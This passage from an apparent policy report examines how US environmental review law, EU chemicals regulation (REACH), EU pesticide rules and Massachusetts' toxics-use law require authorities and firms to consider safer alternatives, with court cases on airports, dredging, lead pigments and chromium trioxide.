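Congress amended the text in 2023. The statement must now cover "a reasonable range of alternatives" that are technically and economically feasible and "meet the purpose and need of the proposal". For a no-action alternative, the agency must analyse "any negative environmental impacts of not implementing the proposed agency action". Much of this restates what courts had already held. The no-action wording emphasises the harm that doing nothing might cause, whereas the Wingspread statement called for considering doing nothing as a possible way to avoid harm.

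Not all federal agencies have to treat no action as a separate option. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that the department's new handbook encourages its bureaus to include a no-action option but does not require it. The department reasons that an impact statement already compares every option with present conditions, so a reader can see the effect of doing nothing. The comparison does show how each option would change present conditions, but those conditions may also change if the agency does nothing. On Sandy Butte, for example, the air would have deteriorated even without the resort, and a bureau that described only today's air would miss that. A baseline also doesn't oblige an official to consider refusal as one of the choices.

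A reasonable range of alternatives can be very small. Some courts have accepted a comparison of just two options, the agency's preferred one and no action. In a 2025 case about a forest in the North Cascades, the court found it sufficient that the Forest Service had studied those two in depth and briefly discussed eleven others it had rejected.

The burden of proof falls mainly on opponents, who must show that the agency acted unreasonably. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts typically dismiss a complaint about a missing alternative if nobody raised it while the agency was taking comments. An opponent who proposes an alternative in time has a stronger position, because the agency then has to explain why it rejected the proposal. The Hualapai Tribe won a ruling in Arizona in 2024 partly because the government had not considered the alternative well designs the tribe had proposed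 in its comments.

### Whoever defines the purpose defines the alternatives

Since an alternative must meet the purpose and need, an agency can exclude an option by writing a purpose that the option can't serve. *Federal Environmental Impact Statements* quotes federal highway guidance from 1990, which says that the purpose and need "drives the process for alternatives consideration". The article argues that agencies inflate the need for their projects and so cause needless environmental harm.

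The best-known American case began when Burlington Air Express, a cargo carrier, decided to move its freight-sorting hub out of Fort Wayne, Indiana. It investigated 17 sites in four states and chose the airport at Toledo, Ohio. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Toledo's airport authority and local and state governments had persuaded the carrier by promising $58 million in construction, more than half of it for a sorting facility. Many residents objected, partly because of noise from a projected 44 takeoffs and landings a night.

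The expansion needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's impact statement did not assess the sites that Burlington had rejected, and residents argued that it should at least have studied leaving the hub in Fort Wayne. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled for the FAA on this point, according to Environmental Law Reporter's digest of the case, *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991). Under the rule given in LexPlug's student brief, *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey*, an agency may define its objective by the applicant's specific, local goals, as long as that objective is reasonable. The agency then need not study in detail any option that fails to meet the objective.

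The one dissenting judge accepted that Toledo might well be the only suitable site, but argued that neither the public nor the FAA could know this because the FAA had refused to look into the others.

The majority's view has a practical argument in its favor. The FAA was deciding whether to approve an expansion at Toledo, and the carrier presumably knew more than the FAA did about running a freight network. But the carrier had carried out its own alternatives assessment when it searched among 17 sites, and it used its own criteria. A site where fewer people would have been woken at night could have been rejected because it cost more to operate. Unless somebody compares the rejected sites by their effects on residents, nobody can tell whether a quieter site would have served the carrier nearly as well.

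Three years earlier, a trial court in California had reached the opposite result in a similar dispute, summarized in Environmental Law Reporter's *California ex rel. Van de Kamp v. Marsh* (1989). The Army Corps of Engineers had approved filling a wetland for air cargo buildings at Oakland Airport without preparing an impact statement. The court held that the Corps should have considered moving some or all of the cargo services to nearby airports. Unlike in the other case, the Corps had written no full statement, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. Still, the California court treated the purpose as handling the region's air cargo rather than expanding one airport, and that was enough to make other airports alternatives the Corps had to consider.

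In its 1981 guidance, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) also favoured a wider search. It told agencies to focus on whether an alternative was reasonable rather than on whether the applicant liked it or could carry it out.

German courts have mostly taken the narrow view. In a 2009 ruling about Münster/Osnabrück airport, the Federal Administrative Court held that an option is not an alternative if it amounts to a different project. Winter shows how this affects the plan to deepen the river Weser. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority may not normally approve a project that worsens the quality of a river, as this dredging would. The authority can make an exception only if no significantly better environmental option could meet the same needs without disproportionate cost. The project automatically passes this part of the test if the authority defines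 the need as access for large ships, but if it defines the need as port capacity for the region, it has to examine the port of Wilhelmshaven before it can use the exception.

In a 2017 ruling on dredging the Elbe, the same court defined the purpose narrowly as Hamburg's own transport capacity, so unloading ships at Wilhelmshaven did not count as an alternative. Winter thinks the wording of the EU water law supports a broader reading, because the exception refers to "socio-economic needs" rather than a project's aims. He acknowledges that if Wilhelmshaven counts as an alternative, Rotterdam and Antwerp might too, and he leaves open whether EU law requires a German authority to look that far.

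The table shows how the definition of purpose changes the list of options. The pipeline in the last row is from a 2025 appeals court decision that let federal energy regulators leave out non-gas alternatives.

| Project | Narrow purpose | Broader purpose | Option that only the broader purpose admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport expansion, Toledo | Bring the cargo hub to Toledo | Give the carrier a workable hub | Staying in Fort Wayne |
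| Dredging the Weser | Let large ships reach the river's ports | Give the region port capacity | Using Wilhelmshaven |
| Dredging the Elbe | Increase Hamburg's capacity | Increase the capacity of northern German ports | Unloading at Wilhelmshaven |
| Gas pipeline, Indiana | Carry gas to the applicant | Supply the applicant with energy | A source other than gas |

A purpose with several parts can also exclude alternatives. German courts let an authority ignore any option that would sacrifice an independent part of the aim. If a planned road is meant to carry both local and long-distance traffic, the authority can ignore a less damaging route that serves only long-distance traffic. Winter objects that local drivers' needs might be met in some other way. The less damaging route and a separate local measure could together serve both kinds of traffic, but an authority that tests each option alone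 would miss that combination.

The no-action option depends on a similar choice. In another 2025 case, federal regulators assumed that the Tennessee Valley Authority would build a gas-fired turbine whether or not they approved a pipeline, and the court accepted this. On that assumption, refusing the pipeline would not prevent the turbine's emissions, so no action looks less beneficial than it otherwise would. The assumption may well have been right, but it greatly affected the comparison.

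### Who picks the options in the European Union

US law makes the agency responsible for the range of options, even when a private firm has proposed the project. The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment, which covers individual projects, gives the developer more control. It originally required developers to submit an outline of "the main alternatives studied by the developer", so a developer who had studied none had nothing to outline.

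In 2012 the European Commission proposed an objective standard that would have required the assessment to cover reasonable alternatives relevant to the project. The European Parliament supported the idea. The compromise that became law in 2014 instead requires a description of the "reasonable alternatives studied by the developer" and the main reasons for the option chosen.

Winter calls this compromise "enigmatic". Read literally, it lets a developer leave out any alternative that it didn't study or that wasn't reasonable. The amendment could therefore require less than the text it replaced. The original intention was to strengthen the assessment, but Winter concludes that the wording doesn't allow a court to read it as a duty to study the reasonable alternatives. The developer's honesty about what it studied can still be checked. For example, if it had discussed another site with officials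 or neighbours, they could testify that it had studied that site.

Public authorities have less freedom when they draw up plans and programmes. A separate 2001 directive on strategic environmental assessment requires them to assess "reasonable alternatives taking into account the objectives and the geographical scope" of the plan. An authority can't avoid an obvious option by declining to study it. But because the standard refers to the plan's own objectives, an authority can narrow the alternatives by writing narrow objectives.

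The difference between the two directives makes some sense if a plan comes first, because a later review of a single dredging project can concentrate on how to dredge. Where there is no plan, as with Germany's ports, the directive leaves the options to the developer at the only stage where anyone compares them. German courts partly make up for this by requiring authorities that approve roads and other infrastructure to weigh all the interests affected. They treat considering alternatives as a core part of that weighing, even for projects that need no environmental impact assessment.

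### US law since 2025

For more than four decades, US agencies applied NEPA under regulations that CEQ first issued in 1978. CEQ relied on an executive order by President Carter because the statute gave it no clear power to make binding rules. In November 2024 an appeals court panel held that CEQ had never had such power, although most of the full court later declined to endorse the panel's reasoning. President Trump revoked Carter's order in January 2025. CEQ withdrew the regulations effective April 2025 and made the withdrawal final in January 2026.

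Each agency now writes its own procedures. The Department of the Interior, which manages much of the country's federal land, completed its rule in February 2026 and moved most of its procedures into a handbook that it can change more quickly than a regulation. When a private firm applies for a permit, its goals will also inform the statement of purpose and need. Critics told the department that this would exclude alternatives. The department replied that officials must consider the applicant's goals but need not adopt them, and that its 2008 regulations contained the same idea. Those regulations also directed officials to consider the public interest.

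Other changes give applicants more influence over the comparison. The 2023 amendments require agencies to have procedures that allow applicants to prepare impact statements, and the department now accepts such statements under its own standards. It also tells bureaus to commission new research only if the results are essential to a reasoned choice among the alternatives and the cost is not unreasonable. The comparison can therefore include less evidence on an unfamiliar alternative than on the applicant's proposal, a problem that also arises with untested chemicals. Since CEQ's regulations lapsed, some agencies have also stopped inviting comments on draft statements, so outsiders have fewer chances to propose an alternative, even though courts have penalized them for proposing one too late.

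Courts also give agencies more latitude than they used to. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would connect the oil-producing Uinta Basin to the national network. An appeals court had faulted the railway's impact statement for not fully examining the extra drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed in May 2025, holding that an agency need not evaluate the effects of separate projects and that courts should accept an agency's choices "so long as they fall within a broad zone of reasonableness".

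The ruling mainly concerned which effects an agency must study, but the Supreme Court included judgments about what is "feasible" among those that deserve deference. Behimer and Courchesne object that it took this deference from a 1983 case about storing nuclear waste, in which the earlier judges were discussing predictions "at the frontiers of science". Their criticism has particular force for alternatives. Whether a company could drill fewer wells a year and still make money is a question that a judge can follow without deferring to specialist predictions of that kind. (Behimer worked on NEPA cases at an environmental law clinic, so he comes to the subject from the challengers' side.)

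They also see a conflict with a 2024 ruling in which the Supreme Court told judges to use their own judgment about the limits of an agency's powers. This second objection is weaker, because a court can sensibly defer to an agency on how many drilling plans to compare without deferring to it on what a statute means.

Agencies win most of the cases that reach a decision. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner's *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* covers 32 federal appeals court decisions from 2025. Agencies won 22, lost three and had mixed results in six. In the remaining case, the majority did not rule on NEPA. Nine cases included a challenge to the alternatives, and the agency lost on that point in only one. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies on getting projects approved, reviewed 44 trial and appeals court decisions that applied *Seven County* in its first year. Agencies won more than 80% of them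 (*One Year After Seven County*, 2026). Neither figure measures how good the comparisons were, because an agency wins if its work was reasonable, even if a better comparison was possible.

The only agency loss over alternatives in 2025 concerned an oil project in Alaska. The Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management had structured its comparison around options that would fully develop the oil field. The court accepted that standard but found that the bureau had approved an option that departed from it without adequately explaining why. An agency that uses a strict purpose to limit the options it studies must apply that purpose to its final choice or explain the exception.

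In a case that WilmerHale describes, the federal district court in Alaska went further, holding that the Forest Service had in effect decided the outcome in advance by building its growth projections into the statement of purpose and need. Any option that allowed for less growth would have failed by definition. Agencies may still adopt an applicant's goals, as the FAA did at Toledo, but this ruling shows that a purpose can still be too narrow after *Seven County*.

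In February 2026 a federal court in Washington, D.C. ruled against the Bureau of Land Management over a large oil drilling project in Wyoming. According to Environmental Law Reporter's digest of *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. U.S. Dept. of the Interior* (2026), the bureau had dropped two alternatives without further analysis, one that would have slowed the pace of drilling and one that would have reduced greenhouse gas emissions. The court held that the bureau had failed to rigorously evaluate a reasonable range of options. The suit dates from 2022, so the bureau had approved the project while CEQ's regulations were still in force. An agency that follows the newer, looser procedures might fare better.

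The court also cancelled the impact statement and the approval that rested on it, a stronger remedy than challengers can now count on. In *Seven County* the Supreme Court said a flawed statement need not undo an approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a fuller study. WilmerHale finds that courts have increasingly sent statements back for correction while leaving the approval in place. Even in the Wyoming case, NEPA allows the bureau to study the two missing alternatives properly and then approve the original project again.

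## How does the law work when a safer alternative can block approval?

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, goes further than NEPA because it begins with a prohibition. After a set date, nobody may sell or use a substance on its authorization list without permission. In many cases, the European Commission must refuse permission if the applicant can't show that no suitable alternative exists, or if the risk outweighs the benefits.

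### From listing to decision

The law's main articles appear in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021), which settled a dispute over two lead-based pigments. Others appear in a 2023 judgment on chromium trioxide. The University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023) reprints that judgment in Danish with a summary.

The authorization list is Annex XIV of the regulation. The Commission chooses substances for it from a longer candidate list of "substances of very high concern", many of which cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm. It adds only a few at a time because it has to consider how many applications ECHA can handle.

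Each listing sets a sunset date, when the ban begins for anyone without an authorization, and an application deadline at least 18 months earlier. A firm that applies by the deadline may continue after the sunset date until the Commission decides, however long that takes.

The application must contain a chemical safety report, which estimates the risk from the use, and an analysis of alternatives. The analysis covers the alternatives' risks, their technical and economic feasibility, and any relevant research the applicant is doing or planning. If the analysis shows that suitable alternatives exist, the applicant must add a substitution plan with a timetable.

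ECHA then publishes a general description of the uses and invites outsiders to send information about alternatives. Two of its committees have ten months to draft their opinions on the application. The Committee for Risk Assessment considers the risk from the use and, where relevant, the risks of the alternatives. The Committee for Socio-economic Analysis considers costs and benefits, and whether suitable alternatives are available.

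The Commission has three months after receiving the ECHA committees' opinions to draft a decision, which it submits to a committee of member states before adopting it. The Commission does not have to follow the opinions. An authorization normally comes with conditions and always has a review date.

### Two routes to an authorization

Under Article 60(2), the Commission must grant an authorization if the applicant shows that the risk is adequately controlled, which broadly means keeping exposure below the level at which harm begins. A safer alternative can't block approval on this route, but the applicant still has to analyse alternatives, so the duty resembles NEPA's.

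Applicants need Article 60(4), often called the socio-economic route, if their substance has no known safe level of exposure or if they can't show that exposure stays below the safe level. They must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that there is no suitable alternative. As under NEPA, the estimated risk therefore determines how much the comparison with alternatives matters.

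Under Article 60(5), an alternative is suitable if it meets two conditions. Switching to it must reduce the overall risk to health and the environment, taking into account the safety measures already in place, and it must be technically and economically feasible for the applicant. The European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020), a note on how to apply a 2019 ruling about the pigments, also distinguishes alternatives that are suitable in the EU generally from those that the applicant and its customers can use.

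To be suitable in general, an alternative must be safer, feasible for firms in the EU, and available in sufficient quantity under the laws that govern its sale. A process does not count if it works only in a laboratory or is still in development by the sunset date, or by the date of the decision if the firm applied late. According to ClientEarth's *A Fresh Coat of Paint on the Analysis of Alternatives* (2019), the ruling also counts as an alternative a change to the end product that makes the substance's function unnecessary. Tickner and colleagues recommend this broader kind of search.

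On the socio-economic route, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Result of the search for alternatives | Decision |
|---|---|
| Nothing suitable in the EU | The Commission may authorize the use if the benefits outweigh the risk |
| Something suitable in the EU, but not feasible for the applicant or its customers | The Commission may authorize the use on the same condition, if the applicant submits a substitution plan |
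| Something suitable and feasible for the applicant | The Commission must refuse |

A safer alternative blocks approval only when the applicant could adopt it. Ashford would probably find this too static, since a process that needs two more years of development does not count against the applicant. The substitution plan partly addresses his concern by committing the applicant to a schedule of actions, which can include research. But the Commission requires a plan only if somebody else has already made an alternative work.

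### Lead in yellow paint

Lead sulfochromate yellow and lead chromate molybdate sulfate red are bright, durable pigments that manufacturers have used in paint for steel bridges, warning signs and yellow road markings. The Commission listed both in 2012 because they can cause cancer and damage human reproduction, and set a sunset date of 21 May 2015.

In November 2013 the company DCC Maastricht applied to sell the pigments for six uses. Its examples of products that needed them included cranes, farm machinery, car boot covers and containers for pharmaceutical waste. One respondent to the public consultation said that, under certain conditions, alternatives were on the EU market for all six uses.

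Two member states and Norway also told the committee of member states that nobody on their territory used lead chromates for yellow road markings. One of the two member states had banned that use 20 years earlier, which is strong evidence that alternatives are feasible, at least for road markings. Even so, 23 member states voted for the authorization. Sweden and two others voted against, and two abstained.

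The Commission adopted the authorization in September 2016. It did not consider the risk adequately controlled, so it relied on Article 60(4). It allowed the pigments only where no other substance could achieve the performance a product needed. Paint makers and other users had until June 2017 to send ECHA detailed proof that they needed the pigments. DCC Maastricht had until the end of 2017 to submit a more precise description of the uses. The Commission also limited annual sales to 2,100 tonnes of the yellow pigment and 900 tonnes of the red.

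Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the decision in March 2019 (case T-837/16). ClientEarth, an environmental law group, notes that this was the first court ruling on whether a REACH authorization was legal. The Commission appealed to the Court of Justice, which upheld the annulment in February 2021 (C-389/19 P).

The Commission accepted that the applicant has to prove the absence of alternatives, but objected to the General Court's statement that an applicant fails if uncertainties remain. The Commission argued that no applicant could ever succeed under that standard, because every scientific assessment leaves some uncertainty. The Court of Justice answered that the General Court had not required certainty. The Commission may grant an authorization if the remaining uncertainties are negligible, provided it has examined the matter in detail and checked enough reliable information.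 If the applicant's evidence still falls short, the Commission must refuse.

Neither ruling defines "negligible", which leaves the Commission some room. But the burden of proof clearly falls on the applicant, whereas under NEPA it falls mainly on opponents. ClientEarth reads the General Court's ruling to mean that outsiders don't have to prove an alternative works, and that if they raise a serious doubt, the applicant has to answer it. ClientEarth campaigns on this subject and had itself challenged another authorization, but the Court of Justice's treatment of the burden supports its reading.

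The conditions also weakened the Commission's case. The Commission described them as objective limits on a partial authorization, but the Court of Justice disagreed, because allowing the pigments only where nothing else will do repeats the test in Article 60(4). Each paint maker would have had to decide for itself whether an alternative existed. The requirement that users submit proof by June 2017 weakened the case further, since it showed that the Commission had approved the uses before finding out whether anyone needed the pigments.

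In its remaining argument, the Commission conceded that alternatives were on the market but said that they did not perform as well. It had set the acceptable loss of performance at zero, so it considered none of them technically feasible. It added that judging feasibility requires first deciding how much loss is tolerable, and that this decision was within its discretion.

The general point is right, because any assessor who applies a pass mark for performance has to choose one. But the Court of Justice held that it is unlawful to require no loss of performance at all. Such a rule adds a condition that is not in the regulation and is "likely to prevent that replacement" which the regulation exists to promote. It would also have favoured the old pigments, because customers write their specifications around the product they already buy, and a replacement that must match it on shade, opacity,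 heat stability and weather resistance will usually fail on at least one. The Court did not say how much loss an applicant has to accept.

Sweden's victory left the pigments on the market, because a firm that applies for authorization in time may keep selling until it gets a decision. Both the Commission and the General Court had overlooked this rule, and the court had assumed, as the Commission told it, that the pigments would come off the market. Once the decision was void, DCC Maastricht was waiting for one again and could sell the pigments without the annual limits. It could also have resumed sales for road marking and for professional painting of metal, two uses for which its authorization would have run out in May 2019 because it had not asked for a renewal.

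The Court of Justice therefore kept the unlawful authorization in force until the Commission adopted a new decision. Sweden, Denmark and Finland had opposed this, but it was the more protective choice because the same pigments would otherwise have faced fewer restrictions.

### Chromium trioxide and the problem of broad descriptions

Platers use chromium trioxide to give metal parts a hard coating that resists wear and corrosion. The chemical causes cancer, and ECHA's risk committee has found no safe level of exposure, so companies can get approval to use it only through the socio-economic route.

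In 2015 the German company Lanxess and several other firms applied on behalf of a whole supply chain for authorization of six categories of use. These included functional chrome plating, which they estimated took place at up to 1,590 sites, and surface treatment in the construction, car, metal-finishing and general engineering industries. The European Parliament objected in 2019 that the descriptions were too general for anyone to assess whether safer alternatives existed. The Commission removed one category, decorative plating, and authorized the other five in December 2020.

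The European Commission tried to narrow the broadest categories by listing properties. A firm treating metal surfaces for general engineering could use chromium trioxide if its product needed at least one of 16 listed properties, including corrosion resistance, wear resistance, food safety, electrical conductivity and electrical insulation. Almost all coatings need at least one of these. ECHA's socio-economic committee had concluded that there were no suitable alternatives for the broad categories, but it could not rule out that alternatives existed for some of the very diverse uses within them.

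The Parliament sued the Commission and won in April 2023 (C-144/21). The Court of Justice annulled the authorization for functional plating, aerospace surface treatment and general surface treatment, and for mixing chromium trioxide for those uses. It upheld the Parliament's two complaints, that the Commission lacked adequate data on the risk and adequate information on alternatives.

The evidence on exposure was limited. For functional plating, the applicants had measurements from 23 companies, fewer than 2% of the firms concerned. The Commission replied that nobody could expect data from more than 1,500 sites. The Court of Justice did not require that much data, but it held that the size of an application cannot justify weaker evidence. Otherwise, applicants could reduce what they had to prove by broadening their request.

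The same reasoning applies to alternatives. Suppose an application covers 100 products and a substitute would work for 90 of them. If the application describes them as one broad category, the applicant can cite the other ten to argue that no substitute serves the use as a whole. The General Court had already ruled out this tactic in the pigments case. According to ClientEarth's digest, the court warned that an applicant who does not define uses narrowly runs a risk, because doubt about one use can undermine the claim for all the others.

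The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21 (European Parliament vs. Commission)* (2025) explains how narrow a description now has to be. Applicants can group products that need the same functions at the same level of performance instead of analysing every product, as long as they justify the groups and an inspector can tell which group a product belongs to. They should avoid phrases such as "various items" and "for demanding sectors". They must also justify each function and the level of performance they claim to need. A firm that says its customers refused a substitute needs robust evidence that it tried to persuade them.

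Under REACH since 2023, an applicant that says it needs a coating of a given hardness has to show why a slightly softer one would not do. This is a check on how applicants define the purpose, and American courts have been reluctant to impose one.

The Commission re-examined the applications still waiting for a decision and found 12 that did not comply, mostly because the applicants had not justified the functions and performance they claimed. It asked for the missing information and scheduled a further committee opinion rather than refusing the applications. The judgments do not forbid this, since the Commission had not yet decided those cases, but it weakens the rule considerably, because an applicant that fails to meet its burden of proof gets another attempt before it faces a refusal.

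The Court of Justice kept the annulled authorization in force for only one year after its 2023 judgment. That year ended on 20 April 2024 without a new decision, and there was still none in May 2025. Firms covered by the original application could still lawfully use chromium trioxide, but the authorization's conditions and monitoring duties no longer applied to them. They still had to follow general workplace law, including the EU's exposure limit for chromium. The Commission noted that after an earlier annulment, the authorization holder had voluntarily continued to meet at least some of the conditions.

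| | Lead chromate pigments | Chromium trioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | February 2012 | April 2013 |
| Application | November 2013 | 2015 |
| Sunset date | May 2015 | September 2017 |
| Authorization | September 2016 | December 2020 |
| Annulment | March 2019, upheld February 2021 | April 2023 |
| Position after annulment | Old conditions stay until a new decision | Old conditions lapsed in April 2024, and use continues |

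In both cases the applicants could continue past the sunset date. If a firm applied on time, the ban takes effect for it only if the Commission refuses the application, so delay benefits the firm. Delay is also common. The Commission said in 2025 that applications had gone "well beyond the current capacities" of the system.

### Approval when others have already switched

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 16.9.2024* (2024) shows how the Commission now handles the middle case, in which alternatives exist but the applicant can't use them. It allows a French firm, Ugitech Saint-Etienne, to plate stainless steel bars with chromium trioxide. The bars mainly become cylinder rods for corrosive environments.

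ECHA's socio-economic committee found that technically and economically feasible alternatives were on sale in the EU, but they did not yet work for Ugitech. They deposited the coating too slowly, were hard to use on long bars moving continuously through the plant, and produced a softer coating that was less resistant to corrosion.

The Commission no longer treats an alternative as unsuitable just because it performs worse. It asks whether the applicant or its customers could accommodate the loss of performance "by applying a reasonable additional effort". It accepted that Ugitech could not do so yet. In a single paragraph, the Commission noted that suitable alternatives were available in the EU and concluded that Ugitech had proved the absence of suitable alternatives, because the firm had submitted a credible substitution plan. The two statements are consistent only if "suitable" means suitable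 for firms in general in the first and suitable for Ugitech in the second.

Ugitech asked for 14 years and got 12, counted from its application in 2022. The committee thought the plan allowed too much time for some steps, including three years to evaluate the investment and allocate a budget. During the 12 years, the firm must measure workers' exposure at least once a year. It must also record its efforts to convince customers to accept chromium-free products and show authorities the record on demand.

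Ugitech received approval even though an alternative was available to other firms, but that availability affected the terms. Ugitech had to produce a plan, which the committee used to shorten the authorization. Evidence on results is needed to tell whether such plans lead firms to switch sooner than they otherwise would.

The feasibility test depends on the applicant's own equipment and customers, so a firm that has invested little in alternatives may find it easier to show that it can't use them. A rival that has already paid for a chromium-free line might reasonably complain about this. The Commission guards against the problem mainly by insisting on evidence of effort.

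### Pesticides and "essential use"

EU pesticide law reverses the burden of proof. Regulation 1107/2009 designates some approved ingredients as candidates for substitution because of properties such as toxicity or persistence. When a company asks a member state to authorize a product containing one, Article 50 requires the national authority to compare the product with other ways of controlling the same pest, including nonchemical methods.

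The authority must refuse or restrict a product's use on a particular crop if the comparison shows that a significantly safer product or method exists and that switching would bring no significant economic or practical disadvantage. Enough different chemicals or farming methods must also remain to keep pests from becoming resistant, and the authority must consider effects on minor crops. A farmer may need a more hazardous product in reserve because pests adapt to the safer one, a concern with no real equivalent in choosing a paint pigment.

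Doubt about alternatives counts in the applicant's favour under Article 50, rather than against the applicant as it does under REACH, because the authority can refuse only after finding that a substitute exists and is practical. Refusals are probably uncommon even where a safer product is on sale, since all the conditions have to hold at once.

The "essential use" concept would also make the test stricter. A&O Shearman's *REACHing For Resilience* summarizes a Commission policy paper under which firms could use the most harmful substances only if the use was necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and there were no acceptable alternatives. The condition on alternatives resembles Article 60(4). The first condition would require applicants to justify the purpose as well as the means, as in Winter's ambitious form of assessment.

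An essential-use test would replace a very different measure of benefit. For most authorized uses of chromium trioxide, the socio-economic committee calculated the benefit solely from the jobs that would be lost if the Commission refused authorization. That benefit exceeded the estimated harm to health even under the committee's worst-case assumptions. Almost any established industry would pass by that measure, regardless of what it makes. Under an essential-use test, a coating that keeps an aircraft part from corroding would probably qualify, but one that makes a tap shine probably would not, even if both supported the same number of jobs.

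The drawback is that somebody has to decide what society needs. Officials can roughly estimate the number of jobs and illnesses, but they have no comparable method for ranking the need for musical instruments against the need for sports equipment.

### Where the rules stand in 2026

In 2020 the Commission promised a full revision of REACH, which could have added an essential-use test to the law, among other changes. An internal review board rejected a first draft in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue the proposal, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). She said it would be wrong to reopen REACH when firms need legal certainty. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reports that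 chemical industry groups welcomed the announcement and that civil society groups had already criticized the industry's lobbying.

The Commission plans smaller changes through committee procedure, which lets it amend the technical annexes with the approval of member states' representatives and without a new law from the Parliament and the Council. It does not appear to be considering changes to the authorization procedure itself. The two-part test in Article 60(4) therefore remains, as does the Court of Justice's strict reading of the burden of proof. The Parliament can still go to court when it thinks the Commission has applied the test too loosely, as it did over chromium trioxide.

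Chromium trioxide may leave the authorization system. In April 2025 ECHA proposed a restriction that would ban it and related chromium(VI) compounds except in listed categories of use that meet limits on workers' exposure and on emissions. A plating firm in one of those categories would have to meet the limits instead of proving that it has no alternative. That would relieve an overloaded system, but regulators would go back to asking how much exposure is acceptable instead of whether there is an alternative.

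A restriction, the other main tool in REACH, is a ban or limit that applies to everyone, with exceptions written into the rule. Alternatives affect which exceptions the authorities grant and for how long. In the largest current example, five national authorities proposed in January 2023 to ban all PFAS, a group of more than 10,000 fluorine-containing chemicals that persist in the environment for a very long time or break down into others that do. Firms use them in textiles, food packaging, medical devices, semiconductors and many other products.

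Banning PFAS as a group would guard against companies replacing one chemical with a close relative, as they did when they replaced bisphenol A with bisphenol S. A plater or textile maker could not switch to another PFAS.

White & Case's *Europe's PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026) describes a disagreement between ECHA's two committees about the exceptions. In its final opinion, from March 2026, the risk committee favours a ban after 18 months with very few exceptions, mainly for protective equipment. It estimates that a full ban would cut emissions by 96% over 30 years, compared with 76% for the proposal with its many exceptions, a difference of about 700,000 tonnes.

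In its draft opinion, the socio-economic committee supports many more exceptions, most of them lasting five or 12 years beyond the initial 18 months. It agrees that any discussion of exceptions should start from an analysis of alternatives, but it does not think the lack of an alternative is enough to justify an exception. It says the authorities should also compare the emissions that an exception would allow with the costs it would avoid, so society might sometimes have to do without a product that has no substitute.

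The committee also doesn't want exceptions to outlast the reason for them. It declined to support a broad 20-year exception for spare parts, partly because the exception would apply even where PFAS-free parts were available. It also criticized the choice of five- and 12-year periods as rather arbitrary. Fixed periods are easier to administer than thousands of individual applications, but they can't closely match the progress of each substitute.

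This comes close to an essential-use judgment, as the case of instrument strings for professional musicians shows. The committee considered an exception for strings made with one fluorine-containing plastic. It had no data on the costs and concluded only that the exception "could be justified", depending on how much weight policymakers give to cultural value.

Missing information has a different effect here than in the court cases. Neither committee has evaluated eight sectors that the national authorities added later, including printing, machinery and military uses. The socio-economic committee recommends a temporary exception for every use in these sectors until it is assessed. Ignorance about alternatives was a reason to refuse approval in the pigments case, but here it is a reason to let the use continue, at least for a time. That is understandable when a single rule covers thousands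 of products and the authorities may not know which ones hospitals depend on. It also gives firms in those sectors less reason to volunteer evidence that a substitute works.

The socio-economic committee expects to finish its opinion by the end of 2026. The Commission has said it will present its proposal soon afterwards, and adoption could follow in 2027.

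## Do these duties change what is made, used and built?

EU consumption of chromium compounds fell sharply around the time that chromium trioxide joined REACH's candidate list in late 2010. ECHA's *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process* (2021) points out that the recession of those years could explain the fall just as well as the law could. Most of the evidence on duties to consider alternatives is weak in the same way, because it shows that something changed after a law arrived but not what would have happened without the law.

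### Massachusetts: firms must plan but need not act

The Massachusetts legislature passed the Toxics Use Reduction Act unanimously in 1989. The state's industry association and a public interest group that campaigned on such issues both backed the act, according to TURI's *Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA)*. The act applies to manufacturers and some other businesses that have at least ten full-time employees and use more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical.

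Each year these firms report how much of each chemical they used, shipped in products, turned into waste and released. They also pay a fee based on the number of chemicals and employees. Every two years they must draw up a plan that identifies ways to use or waste less of each chemical and works out which would save money.

A firm doesn't have to carry out any of its plan, according to the *Toxics Use Reduction Information Release* (2026) from MassDEP, the state's environment department. The department audits several plans a year but doesn't approve them. Instead, a planner it has certified signs them off. In Winter's terms, this is a weak duty, like NEPA's.

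Unlike NEPA, the act also funds help for firms. The fees support a state office that gives firms free, confidential advice, and the Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI), which explored non-solvent ways to clean metal. TURI trains people, funds research, gives grants and runs a laboratory that tests safer cleaning methods. A small firm that suspects it could clean its parts with water and detergent doesn't have to pay for all the research itself.

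Reported use of toxic chemicals has fallen substantially. The table covers the chemicals and industries that have had the same reporting rules since 2007.

| Change from 2007 to 2024 | Reported quantity | Adjusted for production |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals used | −53% | −71% |
| Waste generated | −33% | −59% |
| Shipped in products | −16% | −49% |
| Released on site | −74% | −84% |
| Sent elsewhere for treatment, recycling or disposal | +6% | −35% |

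To adjust for production, the department uses the firms' own reports of how much their output changed each year. Output rose by 63% in total, so the department divides the 375 million pounds used in 2024 by 1.63, which gives about 230 million pounds, 71% below the 792 million used in 2007. The adjusted figure is the better measure of whether firms have changed how they make things, but the unadjusted one is more useful for judging people's exposure, because a plant's neighbours breathe its total emissions rather than its emissions per unit of output.

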